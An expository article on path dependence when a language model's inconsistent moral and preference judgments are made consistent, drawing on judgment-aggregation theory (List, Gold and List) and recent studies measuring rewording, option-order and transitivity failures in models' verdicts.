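# Path dependence when a model's value judgments are made consistent

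## What does it mean to make a model's value judgments consistent?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give contradictory answers to moral questions. A model may accept a general principle, agree that a particular case falls under it, and still reject the verdict that follows. Making these judgments consistent means changing at least one of the three answers, and logic does not determine which. If the choice depends on the order in which the questions come up, the outcome is path dependent, meaning that the same initial judgments can lead to different final ones.

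The tools for studying this come mostly from judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can reach consistent yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews the field, which grew out of the observation that majority voting can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) had already extended the theory to any agent, whether a person or a group, that takes its questions one after another. Much of the theory also applies to a language model, because it learns from many people and gives separate answers that may contradict each other.

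### Terms

A value judgment is a yes-or-no answer to a moral or preference question. It may concern a principle ("patients have a right to see their own records") or a case ("the assistant should read this patient the scan result"). Accepting a proposition normally means believing it to be true, though List notes that it can also mean wanting it to be true. The agenda is the set of logically connected propositions that need a judgment, along with their negations. It includes the negations because a model can decline to say whether eating meat is wrong without accepting that eating meat is fine.

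A set of judgments is consistent if all of them could be true together. It is complete if it includes either the proposition or its negation for every question on the agenda, and deductively closed if it includes every proposition on the agenda that its members imply. If someone accepts "promises bind" and "this was a promise" but has no view on "this binds", their judgments are consistent but not deductively closed. A set that is both consistent and complete is also deductively closed, because if it left out an implied proposition, it would have to include the negation, which would make it inconsistent.

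The discussion of order also relies on the term "initial disposition", which means the answer an agent gives when it considers a proposition on its own. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is its answer in a fresh conversation containing only that question. This is a simplification, because a model samples its answers and can give different ones on different tries. To account for this variation, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, collected five responses to each question and estimated the probability that a response would support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. A yes-or-no judgment keeps only the most probable answer from such a distribution.

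### Where the judgments come from

A model acquires its judgments in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human-written text, and picks up human moral concepts along the way. For this reason, Anthropic writes in the constitution for its Claude models that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on such concepts by default. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. In preference optimization, they use pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better one, and shift the model towards it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring function rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring function is often itself a model trained on human comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice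 Perspectives* (2026) analyses this arrangement as a form of aggregation, since it compresses many people's judgments into a single numerical reward.

These stages do not contribute equally. Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions, barely changed neutrality and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The makers of these datasets wanted to teach general instruction-following, not views on immigration. Preference optimization on two popular datasets then changed the models' values little, apparently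 because the better and worse responses differed more in style than in values. When the researchers built pairs of responses that took opposite stances, direct preference optimization changed the model's values substantially, while proximal policy optimization left them close to where fine-tuning had put them.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a related pattern in much larger systems. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned behaved much like the production versions on a range of safety tests, though the team does not extend the finding to other model families. Both studies measured behaviour topic by topic or test by test, and neither checked whether the resulting judgments were logically consistent. None of the training objectives described above directly rewards such consistency.

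### Three raters and one request

Suppose a developer asks three people how an assistant should handle a request for some information. They judge three propositions:

- P: this person has a right to the information.
- Q: telling them will seriously harm no one.
- R: the assistant should tell them.

All three raters agree that R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. They disagree about the case.

| | P (right) | Q (no serious harm) | R (tell) |
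|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater is consistent. The majority answers are not: the person has a right to the information, nobody will come to serious harm, and yet the assistant should keep quiet. A model that learned each majority answer separately would end up with this contradiction. (Legal scholars found the same pattern in the votes of three-judge courts.)

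The fault is easy to miss. *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) distinguishes a consistent set from one that merely avoids containing both a proposition and its negation. The majority row passes the weaker test, so asking the model each question and then its opposite would not reveal the fault. Testing the answers two at a time would not reveal it either, because any two of them can hold together. P and Q can both be true, P can be true and R false if there is harm, and Q can be true and R false if there is no right. But all three answers cannot hold at once.

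For the same reason, changing any one of the three answers is enough to make them consistent. The agreed rule allows four consistent sets of answers, and three of those differ from the majority's answers on only one question.

| Consistent answers to P, Q, R | Majority answers changed | Who gave these answers | Rater answers contradicted (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | R | Rater 1 | 4 |
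| yes, no, no | Q | Rater 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | P | Rater 3 | 4 |
| no, no, no | P and Q | nobody | 5 |

Consistency rules out the majority row but does not determine which row should replace it. Counting votes does not help, because each majority was two to one, so changing any single answer overrules two people on one question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* goes through the same pattern of votes and arrives at the same three-way tie.

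The choice of repair still affects what the assistant does. One repair has it tell the person, and the other two have it withhold the information. Checking only the verdict in the original case would not distinguish those two, but they lead to different behavior when the facts change. A model that gave up Q still judges that the person has a right to the information and would share it once the danger had passed, whereas a model that gave up P would keep refusing however harmless the information became.

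We could also remove the inconsistency by keeping all three majority answers and dropping the rule that connects them. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show how to treat such a rule as one more question on which people can disagree. Dropping it would be odd here, since the raters all accept it. But people rarely state real moral principles so exactly, and in those cases the connecting rule may well be the least secure of the judgments.

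### Three kinds of order

The word "order" can refer to three different things here, and evidence about one of them does not automatically bear on the others.

The decision path is the order in which an agent settles the propositions on its agenda. In List's account, this order may be temporal, or it may rank the propositions by importance, with the weightier ones first. Under his rule of priority to the past, a new judgment gives way whenever it conflicts with judgments already accepted. Given the majority answers, an agent that settles P and Q first accepts both, and must then accept R against its initial disposition. If it settles P and R first, it accepts the right, rejects telling, and must conclude that telling would do serious harm. If it settles Q and R first, it must deny the right. The six possible orders produce only three outcomes, because the outcome depends only on which proposition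 comes last. Path dependence is strong when two orders give contradictory answers to the same proposition, as they do here for all three. List proved that this can happen only when the initial dispositions are inconsistent.

Training order, the order in which a model sees its training data, resembles a decision path but works by a different mechanism. An update on a new example does not check what earlier examples imply, and later training may overwrite what the model learned from them. That would be closer to priority to the present, an alternative that List mentions and sets aside. Some methods partly protect earlier learning. Proximal policy optimization, as Bhatia and colleagues used it, penalizes the model for moving far from its state after fine-tuning. However, the penalty acts on the probabilities of whole responses, and it protects an inconsistent set of earlier judgments as readily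 as a consistent one. Experiments are needed to determine whether training order works anything like a decision path.

The remaining kind is the order or wording of the options when someone asks the question. A change of judgment that comes only from a change in presentation is a framing effect. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, mention that people rate the same beef differently when the label reads "75% lean" rather than "25% fat". Similarly, a model's answer may flip when options A and B are swapped, even though its training hasn't changed. Gold and List argue that a frame matters when it changes the order in which the agent considers the relevant propositions, and that order changes the verdict. This is plausible for someone who reasons from "lean" to "healthy" to "good". It fits less well when a model merely favours whichever option comes first, since there may be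 no chain of propositions behind that habit. A framing effect in a model is therefore a reason to look for path dependence, but does not establish it.

### What it would mean to preserve the intended values

Several repairs can make a model's judgments consistent, so judging between them requires some idea of what the repair was supposed to keep. The intended values are the judgments that the people shaping the model want it to hold. Dietrich and List distinguish two aims for collective judgments that also apply here. The judgments may reflect what the individuals think, or they may track a truth that is independent of what anyone thinks. Each aim gives a different way to measure a repair.

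The measure for the second aim is accuracy, the share of final judgments that match an independent standard. Q is partly factual, and events could show whether anyone came to harm. But philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts for P to match, so in practice the standard would have to be something like a written policy or the considered answers of experts. Suppose the standard is yes, no, no, because the person has a right to the information but telling them would seriously harm someone. The repair that changes Q then gets all three answers right, and the other two repairs get one right each. The unrepaired majority judgments get two right, even though they contradict each other. Making judgments consistent can therefore make them less accurate, as two of the three simplest repairs do here.

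We can measure how close a set of judgments is to what the raters said without an outside standard. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, which Endriss defines as the number of propositions on which two sets of judgments differ. The last column of the table of repairs gives the sum of the distances to all three raters. The majority answers contradict three of the raters' nine answers, fewer than any consistent set does, and each of the three repairs contradicts one more.

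The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Duddy and Piggins that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice when propositions are logically connected. Raters 1 and 2 disagree on both Q and R, but given the rule, they disagree on R only because they disagree on Q. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of answers into the other. By that count, raters 1 and 2 are one step apart, as are raters 1 and 3, while raters 2 and 3 are two steps apart. The total distance to the raters is then 2 for yes, yes, yes and 3 for each of the other two single-answer repairs. By this measure there is no longer a tie, and the assistant should tell. Which count is right depends on whether the raters' verdicts on R reflect something beyond their answers on P and Q, such as an unease about telling, or merely follow from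 those answers.

Accuracy and closeness can also conflict. If the independent standard were no, no, no, the only fully accurate set would be one that no rater gave and that comes last on both distance counts. A developer who trusts the raters more than the standard would reject that set, but one who hired them only to estimate the standard, knowing they could be wrong, would want it.

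## How inconsistent are models' moral and preference judgments now?

Two decision paths can lead an agent to contradictory answers only if its initial dispositions are inconsistent, so how much the order of its decisions matters for a model depends partly on how often its judgments conflict to begin with. Published rates of conflict range from zero to well over half, mostly because researchers count different things as a conflict.

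A model has contradicted itself only if its answers, correctly recorded, cannot all be true and it keeps giving them when asked again. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a man was wrong to lie to his mother, and in another that he was right. The difference may be chance, which researchers can measure by asking the identical question repeatedly. The conversations may also have described different cases. If the mother was dying in only one of them, both verdicts could be true. Or the model may have said "this could be justified" and someone recorded it as "this is right".

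### Rewriting everyday conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how rewording affects models' verdicts, separately from chance variation. It used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, with "no verdict" as a fifth category. Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict on each post became the baseline. Another model then wrote 11 altered versions of each post, about 32,000 in all, and the four models judged each version once.

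There were three kinds of alterations. Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added an irrelevant detail such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the conflict in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, next to the share of original posts on which a model's three answers were not all the same.

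| Model | Identical question repeated | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface flips are mostly noise, but the columns are not quite comparable. The repeat column counts a post if any of three answers disagreed, while the others compare one new answer with the most common of three. A model that gave a stray verdict 3% of the time on every post would score about 9% in the repeat column and only about 3% in the others. Noise therefore probably explains only part of the surface flips. For GPT-4.1, the surface rate is nearly double the repeat rate even before adjusting for this difference.

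The point-of-view flips exceed the noise however they are counted, but it is less clear that they are contradictions. Although two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that every one kept the core conflict, the researchers acknowledge that a retelling can change how much agency or intent a reader sees. In one of their examples, an ex-boyfriend who gave away "his old gaming chair" becomes "their partner", so the retelling also drops his gender. Differences like these may have caused some of the changed verdicts.

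Persuasion edits are even harder to interpret, because other people's opinions are a kind of evidence. But some of the effects look unreasonable. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his question, three of the four blamed him.

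The researchers also kept the posts the same and changed only the instructions, without adding any moral information. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing directions, changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. These rates would probably be lower on the full collection, because the 100 posts tested were chosen to cover four kinds of verdict equally, including the least stable kinds, which blame both sides or nobody. Four models that reason at length before answering were only slightly more consistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts on the larger sample used for these tests.

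With no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. Part of that comes from the difficulty of classifying the replies. Another model had to sort the free-form replies into the five categories, and two people who sorted 100 replies agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

### Approving and opposing the same act

Changing one verb in a question is much less likely to introduce a new fact than retelling the story is. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. The full study collected 1.35 million answers on only 20 dilemmas, so it provides much better evidence about the effect of wording than about the range of moral questions.

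A model with a settled view should say yes to one question and no to the other, so its probabilities of saying yes to each should add up to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, they added up to about 0.09 on average, because it said no to nearly everything. Huang cautions that some of the planned data for this estimate were missing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, with a total of about 0.26.

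Neutrality, which would not be a contradiction, is unlikely to be the main reason models neither approve nor oppose an action. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of the responses committed to one course of action. Chance is also unlikely to be the main explanation. Huang had the models rate each action on numerical scales, using 24 differently worded forms. In the typical model configuration, random variation between repeats made up about 10% of the variation between forms, and the wording accounted for the rest.

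Huang separated two biases in the Sonnet 4.5 result by changing the order in which "yes" and "no" were printed. Most of the result was a bias towards the word "no", and the rest was a bias towards whichever answer came last. The underlying leaning was still measurable. Two other models read the free-text decisions and agreed on 99.3% of them, and these decisions correlated closely with the numerical ratings (median 0.87). Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from requiring a yes-or-no answer.

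GPT-5.6 Luna's measured consistency depended heavily on the test. With plain yes-or-no answers and reasoning off, its probabilities of saying yes to the approve and oppose questions added up to 0.92, close to the ideal of 1. When it answered with letters standing for yes and no, it leaned towards whichever letter meant yes on both questions, and the total rose to about 1.42. Huang then replaced the approve/oppose pair with questions about two opposite actions. The lean shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with so few dilemmas.

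More reasoning reduced some of these effects. It moved the Sonnet 4.5 total 0.70 closer to 1, and Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting showed only small effects of every kind. But Opus 5 was so decisive on these dilemmas that the wording had little chance to change its answers. Across the models, the format had the most effect where a model rated the two courses about equally and none where it clearly preferred one. Similarly, in the Reddit study, the posts that drew varied verdicts on repetition were also the ones whose verdicts flipped when the text changed. Contradictions are thus concentrated in questions on which the model has no firm view, which are also the questions where a developer would most want to know what decides the answer.

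Opus 5 and Luna are the newest models with results of this kind. No comparable study of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 appears to have come out yet.

### Acting and letting happen

Some pairs of answers conflict only if we add a moral premise. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 scenarios in two versions each. In one scenario, a friend is ready to kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will do it only if you say so, and the question is whether you will. In the second, the friend will do it unless you step in, and the question is whether you will. Answering no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

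Eight mostly older models favoured the same outcome in both versions between 44% and 84% of the time. Gemma-3-12B said no to both questions in 55% of scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash said no to both in only 6%, but yes to both in 23%. These rates are high because Lee and colleagues deliberately kept scenarios on which simulated followers of different ethical theories disagreed. The models said no to both questions in about 30% of those scenarios, compared with 17% in a random sample from the full pool.

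Answering no twice is a contradiction if only the outcome matters. But a person could consistently hold that they should not order the deer's death and also should not override a friend who has decided on it. Many people do think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Much like the three raters' conflict, this one depends on a connecting rule, but here it is far from clear that everyone accepts the rule. The result does show that a developer who cares only about outcomes could not rely on these models to pursue one outcome across both versions.

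### Swapping the options

Swapping the order of two options should not change a moral judgment. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested dozens of models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two people or groups. Each model received a consistency score from 0, if it always picked the same letter after the options were swapped, to 1, if it always saved the same side. Scores varied by model, and models that saved the larger group more often were also more consistent. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that always picks option A saves the larger group exactly half the time.

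A reversal here may still reflect indifference rather than conflicting values. One model, instructed to choose between saving two criminals and two women, wrote that the decision was essentially random and added, "I will select the first group as presented." It saved the criminals, so its indifference appeared as a preference for them. If the women had come first, it would presumably have saved them instead, without any change in what it valued.

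More recent evidence suggests that order effects vary across models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports clear effects of answer order in 20 of 90 comparisons, most of them from GPT-5-mini. That model favoured the last answer by 23.3 percentage points on yes-or-no questions, but the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view more openly. A developer could not correct for both with one fixed adjustment. A verdict can also pass an order test and still be unsound, so *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) treats passing only as a measure of consistency and tests separately whether judgments withstand a user's premises.

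Samway and colleagues also changed whether the model gave its reasons before or after its choice, while keeping the facts of the dilemma the same. The average score for saving the larger group was 0.64 when the reasons came after the choice and 0.79 when they came before it.

### Contradictions within one ethical theory

The highest rate of inconsistency in the recent literature comes from *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), which looked for contradictions in models' reasons as well as their verdicts. The researchers wrote four scenarios and nine prompts for each, three each in the spirit of deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (which judges them by their consequences) and virtue ethics (which focuses on the agent's character). Three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered each prompt once.

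Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated every answer into modal logic, a formal language for expressing what is obligatory, permitted or possible. Each scenario has three answers under each theory, which form three pairs. The contradiction rate is the share of pairs the researchers judged to conflict.

The rate of conflicting pairs reached 78% (seven of nine pairs across the three models) for deontological prompts about lying to a mother with dementia. For the whole study, the published tables add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or 18%. Two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and theory had no conflicting pairs.

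Even the lower figure probably overstates how often the models contradicted themselves, because the three prompts were not paraphrases of one another. One said that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another said that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her. Both then asked, "Is this morally correct?", but "this" meant lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second. We would expect a consistent model to answer the two questions differently.

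The translation adds a further problem. Llama replied to the first prompt that the morality of the choice depends on motivations and consequences, and to the second that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, with long-term consequences in mind. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair among the seven conflicts that produce the 78% figure because the two conditions do not mean the same thing. But two statements can differ in meaning and both be true, so the pair is consistent under the definition used in judgment aggregation.

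Another of their examples comes closer to a real conflict. Asked about a library budget, Llama called it "morally correct" to fund smaller branches. In reply to another prompt, it wrote that favouring busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable" from a utilitarian perspective, then recommended serving every branch. The translators rendered "morally correct" as "obligatory", which rules out any alternative. But an act can be right without being obligatory, so the replies contradict each other only under that translation, and both leaned towards equal access.

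The researchers list the loss of nuance in translation as a limitation. Huang's approach worked better because the models that read the free-text answers only had to record which of two courses of action each answer chose. A paragraph of moral argument requires much more interpretation to translate. One answer per prompt is also too few to show how often these models would have given conflicting answers to an identical question.

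### Rankings that go in circles

Comparisons avoid the translation problem, since the answer can be a single digit. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two wrongs was worse and tested whether the answers were transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Their example is a choice among military targets. Striking A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking of the three fits its answers. Reversing any one of the three judgments removes the conflict, as with the raters' majority answers. An agent that took the comparisons one at a time would therefore reach a ranking that depended on which comparison came last.

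In the experiment, Wasson and colleagues had five models compare seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, in all 21 possible pairs. They presented every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of comparisons per model. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off. The researchers read each model's probability of answering "1" or "2" directly instead of sampling answers, so the results contain no sampling noise.

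| Test | Sets that passed, of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches the more probable answer to every comparison | 36 |
| One ranking matches every comparison with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings could produce all the probabilities | 13 |

Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than chance would produce, since a model that flipped a coin for each of the 21 comparisons would form a ranking about once in 400 tries. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

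However, a set of answers can also pass because of the order in which the options appear. If the pairs always list the seven wrongs in the same sequence and a model always picks the first option, its answers will form a perfect ranking, which will reverse when the options are swapped. Grok came close to this at one level of severity, where the swap moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, the swap changed either the ranking or the way the answers failed to form one, so any ranking in those sets depends at least partly on the order of the options.

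### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, every model except Llama 4 passed the first and third tests. All four models ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people in an earlier study had. Gemini failed the mixture test in each of its 12 separate sets but passed it when the sets were averaged.

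A made-up example with three options shows how this can happen. Each number is the probability that a model judges the first option worse than the second.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | More probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

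The preferences in each set form a cycle, in opposite directions, but their average gives a consistent ranking that neither set contains. The average also passes the mixture test, which both sets fail. If every answer in Set 1 came from some ranking, A would rank above B, and B above C, in at least 70% of cases (0.90 + 0.80 − 1). A would therefore rank above C at least 70% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. Set 2 fails for the same reason with the options reversed. For the average, the minimum is 25% and the actual figure is 65%. This is the reverse of the disclosure case, where three consistent raters produced an inconsistent majority.

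Not all averaging is misleading. Huang averaged over the approve and oppose forms of the same question, which cancels a model's tendency to answer "yes", and the result matched what the models wrote in free text. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both presentation order and severity. Averaging over order removes an irrelevant influence, but a model might reasonably rank severe wrongs differently from mild ones, so averaging over severity merges different cases. Their result therefore does not show how much of the apparent agreement came from each kind of averaging.

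An average describes how a model leans across many versions of a question. But when the model has to settle the question in a particular conversation, it answers only one version, with one wording and one order of options, and its later judgments will have to fit that answer.

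## When does the order or framing of questions change what is finally accepted?

List worked out exactly when the order in which an agent settles questions changes its final judgments. His results concern an ideal reasoner that notices every implication of what it has accepted, so they describe a language model only to the extent that the model reasons that way.

### Settling questions one at a time

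For each proposition φ on the agenda, δ(φ) is 1 if the agent's initial disposition is to accept φ, and 0 if it is not. An agent with no view on φ has a 0 for both φ and its negation. The agent goes through the agenda once, in the order of its decision path, and applies the rule of priority to the past:

1. If the propositions it has already accepted imply φ, it accepts φ. If they imply not-φ, it accepts not-φ. Its disposition makes no difference in either case.
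2. If they imply neither, it accepts φ when δ(φ) = 1, and otherwise leaves φ open.

The agent never adds anything that contradicts what it has already accepted, so the outcome is consistent however badly its initial dispositions conflict. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes the same procedure for committees, with a majority vote on each issue in place of the disposition, and credits it to Peleg and Zamir.

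Priority to the past is only sometimes a sensible way to resolve a conflict. List finds it most plausible where the earlier propositions are more important, or where reversing a decision has drawbacks, as when a court departs from precedent or a government breaks a commitment. Neither reason applies when a proposition came first only because a user asked about it first.

### The national service example

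List imagines a person who finds each of these five statements plausible:

- Freedom: young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- Crime: compulsory national service reduces crime among young people.
- Service: compulsory national service is justifiable.
- Freedom rule: if Freedom is true, Service is false.
- Crime rule: if Crime is true, Service is true.

The table follows the person through two orders. Every rejection overrules an initial disposition.

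| Step | First order | Decision | Second order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom | accept | Crime | accept |
| 2 | Freedom rule | accept | Crime rule | accept |
| 3 | Service | reject | Service | accept |
| 4 | Crime | accept | Freedom rule | accept |
| 5 | Crime rule | reject | Freedom | reject |

In the first order, Freedom and the freedom rule imply that national service is unjustifiable, so the person has to reject Service. They can still accept that national service reduces crime, but then they also have to reject the crime rule, because its condition is true and its consequence is false. In the second order, the person has accepted Service by the third step, and at the end they have to deny that young people should be free to make their own plans. Each inference is valid, and the person started with the same views both times.

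The second order also keeps more of the original view, with only one disposition overruled instead of two. The order of questions can therefore lead to a repair that changes more than consistency requires.

The person accepts Service in 92 of the 120 possible orders and rejects it in the other 28. They start out inclined to accept it, and reject it only if they have accepted both Freedom and the freedom rule before they reach it.

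In half of those 28 orders, the person gives up Crime along with Service. Their views on freedom alone then lead them to conclude that national service does not reduce crime, even though those views are no evidence for this factual claim. Gold and List leave whether real people ever follow such paths as an empirical question, since people may sometimes revise their factual beliefs to fit their values.

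### Which conflicts make the order matter

An agent's dispositions are inconsistent with respect to φ if it is disposed to accept two sets of propositions, each consistent on its own, of which one implies φ and the other implies not-φ. List's first theorem states that two orders of questions can lead to contradictory answers on φ if and only if the agent's dispositions are inconsistent in this way.

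To prove this, suppose there are two such sets and a path starts with the members of the first. They cannot conflict with one another, so the agent accepts them all and must then accept φ when it comes next. A path that starts with the second set leads to not-φ in the same way.

For the other direction, suppose some path leads the agent to accept φ. Either the agent was disposed to accept φ, or the dispositions it had already acted on implied φ. In both cases, a consistent set of dispositions implies φ. If another path leads to not-φ, then a consistent set also implies not-φ, so the agent's dispositions are inconsistent with respect to φ.

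The condition applies to one proposition at a time. The person's conflict over national service does not make their views on an unrelated matter, such as eating meat, depend on the order. Although a contradiction implies everything in classical logic, the definition counts only what follows from sets that are consistent on their own. Within the example, all five statements meet the condition, including the two rules.

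List's second theorem covers agents that answer every question and never accept both a proposition and its negation. For them, the order can reverse the answer on φ exactly when their other judgments imply φ or not-φ but they don't accept the one implied. The person in the example accepts Freedom and the freedom rule but not the conclusion that Service is false. A developer could in principle detect the problem without trying different orders, by looking for implications that the model does not accept. But as Gold and List note, this requires computing the implications of every combination of accepted propositions. Twenty propositions have more than a million combinations.

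Order can make a smaller difference even when the dispositions are consistent. Suppose a person accepts "promises bind" and "this was a promise" but has no view on "this binds". If "this binds" comes up last, the person accepts it because the first two judgments imply it. If it comes up first, the person leaves it open, and the procedure never returns to it. The two outcomes differ but don't contradict each other, which List calls weak path dependence. His third theorem states that, for an agent with consistent dispositions, a proposition φ is weakly path-dependent exactly when the agent's judgments imply φ but the agent is not disposed to accept it.

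A second pass through the agenda would remove this weaker kind of path dependence, because the agent would then accept every implication it had missed. It would not remove the strong kind, because each outcome is already consistent after one pass. The agent would find nothing to correct, and the person who had rejected national service would still reject it.

### The three raters' answers in six orders

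By majority vote, the three raters accepted P (the person has a right to the information) and Q (telling them would not seriously harm anyone) but rejected R (the assistant should tell them). If the agent first accepts the rule that R holds exactly when P and Q both do, it must reverse the majority's answer to whichever of the three it considers last.

| Order after the rule | Answers that stand | Answer that follows | Does the assistant tell? |
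|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R or Q, P, R | P yes, Q yes | R yes | yes |
| P, R, Q or R, P, Q | P yes, R no | Q no | no |
| Q, R, P or R, Q, P | Q yes, R no | P no | no |

Two orders end by accepting R, two by rejecting Q and two by rejecting P, so a judgment that comes first is no better protected than one that comes second. The same is true of any conflict in which removing any one judgment leaves the rest compatible. The national service example is more complicated because the freedom pair conflicts with Service and, separately, with the crime pair.

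The agent keeps the connecting rule here because it settled the rule first. If it can instead settle the rule and the other three questions in any order, there are 24 possible orders. In the six where the rule comes last, the agent keeps all three majority answers and rejects the rule.

Someone who controls the order can therefore decide whether the assistant tells, without changing any of the initial judgments. List calls this manipulation by agenda setting and discusses it mainly in relation to committees. A user who chooses the order of the questions would have the same power over a model that followed this procedure.

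### If the newest judgment wins

Under the opposite rule, priority to the present, the newest judgment stands and the agent revises earlier ones to fit. List says only that it must revise them "in a suitable manner", and the three raters' case shows why this is incomplete. Suppose the agent has accepted P and Q, has settled the rule linking them to R, and is now disposed to reject R. Rejecting R is compatible with P alone and with Q alone but not with both, so the agent has to give up one of them, and logic does not determine which. Priority to the past avoids this problem because only the judgment on the new proposition can change, and the earlier judgments already imply what it must be.

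The agent needs a further rule to choose which judgment to drop, and different rules give different results. If it drops its oldest judgment on the case, it concludes that the person has no right to the information. If it drops the more recent of the two, it concludes that telling them would do serious harm. Across all six orders, dropping the oldest judgment gives the same results as reversing the order and giving priority to the past. The agent could also rank its judgments by importance and drop the less important one, and the outcome would then depend on the ranking as well as the order.

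The same gap affects any comparison with training. Even if later examples tend to overwrite earlier ones, we could not predict from that alone which of several older judgments a model would lose.

### Framing as a change of order

Gold and List use the model to explain framing effects. They separate the target proposition, which is the choice itself, from background propositions, which are the facts and principles someone may consider before making it. In their account, a framing effect requires that the person's dispositions be inconsistent with respect to the target, so that some orders of considering the background propositions lead to opposite choices. The two presentations must also cause the person to consider the propositions in such orders. The person may also stop as soon as they reach the target, without taking up other relevant considerations.

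In a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the description gave the number of people each programme would save, 72% of participants chose the certain option. When it gave the number who would die under the same programmes, 78% chose the gamble.

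Gold and List suppose that a participant accepts the facts about both programmes, along with two principles:

- A programme that is certain to save some people is better than one that might save nobody.
- A programme that might avoid all deaths is better than one under which some people are certain to die.

Both principles sound reasonable, but they rank the two programmes in opposite ways. When the programmes are described in terms of lives saved, the participant thinks of the first programme's certainty of saving some people, then of the chance that the second saves nobody, and then of the first principle. Together these imply that the certain option is better. When the programmes are described in terms of deaths, the participant thinks of the first programme's certainty of leaving some people dead, then of the chance that the second avoids all deaths, and then of the second principle,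 which favours the gamble. Either way, the participant reaches a choice at the fourth step without considering the other principle, so they may not notice that the two conflict.

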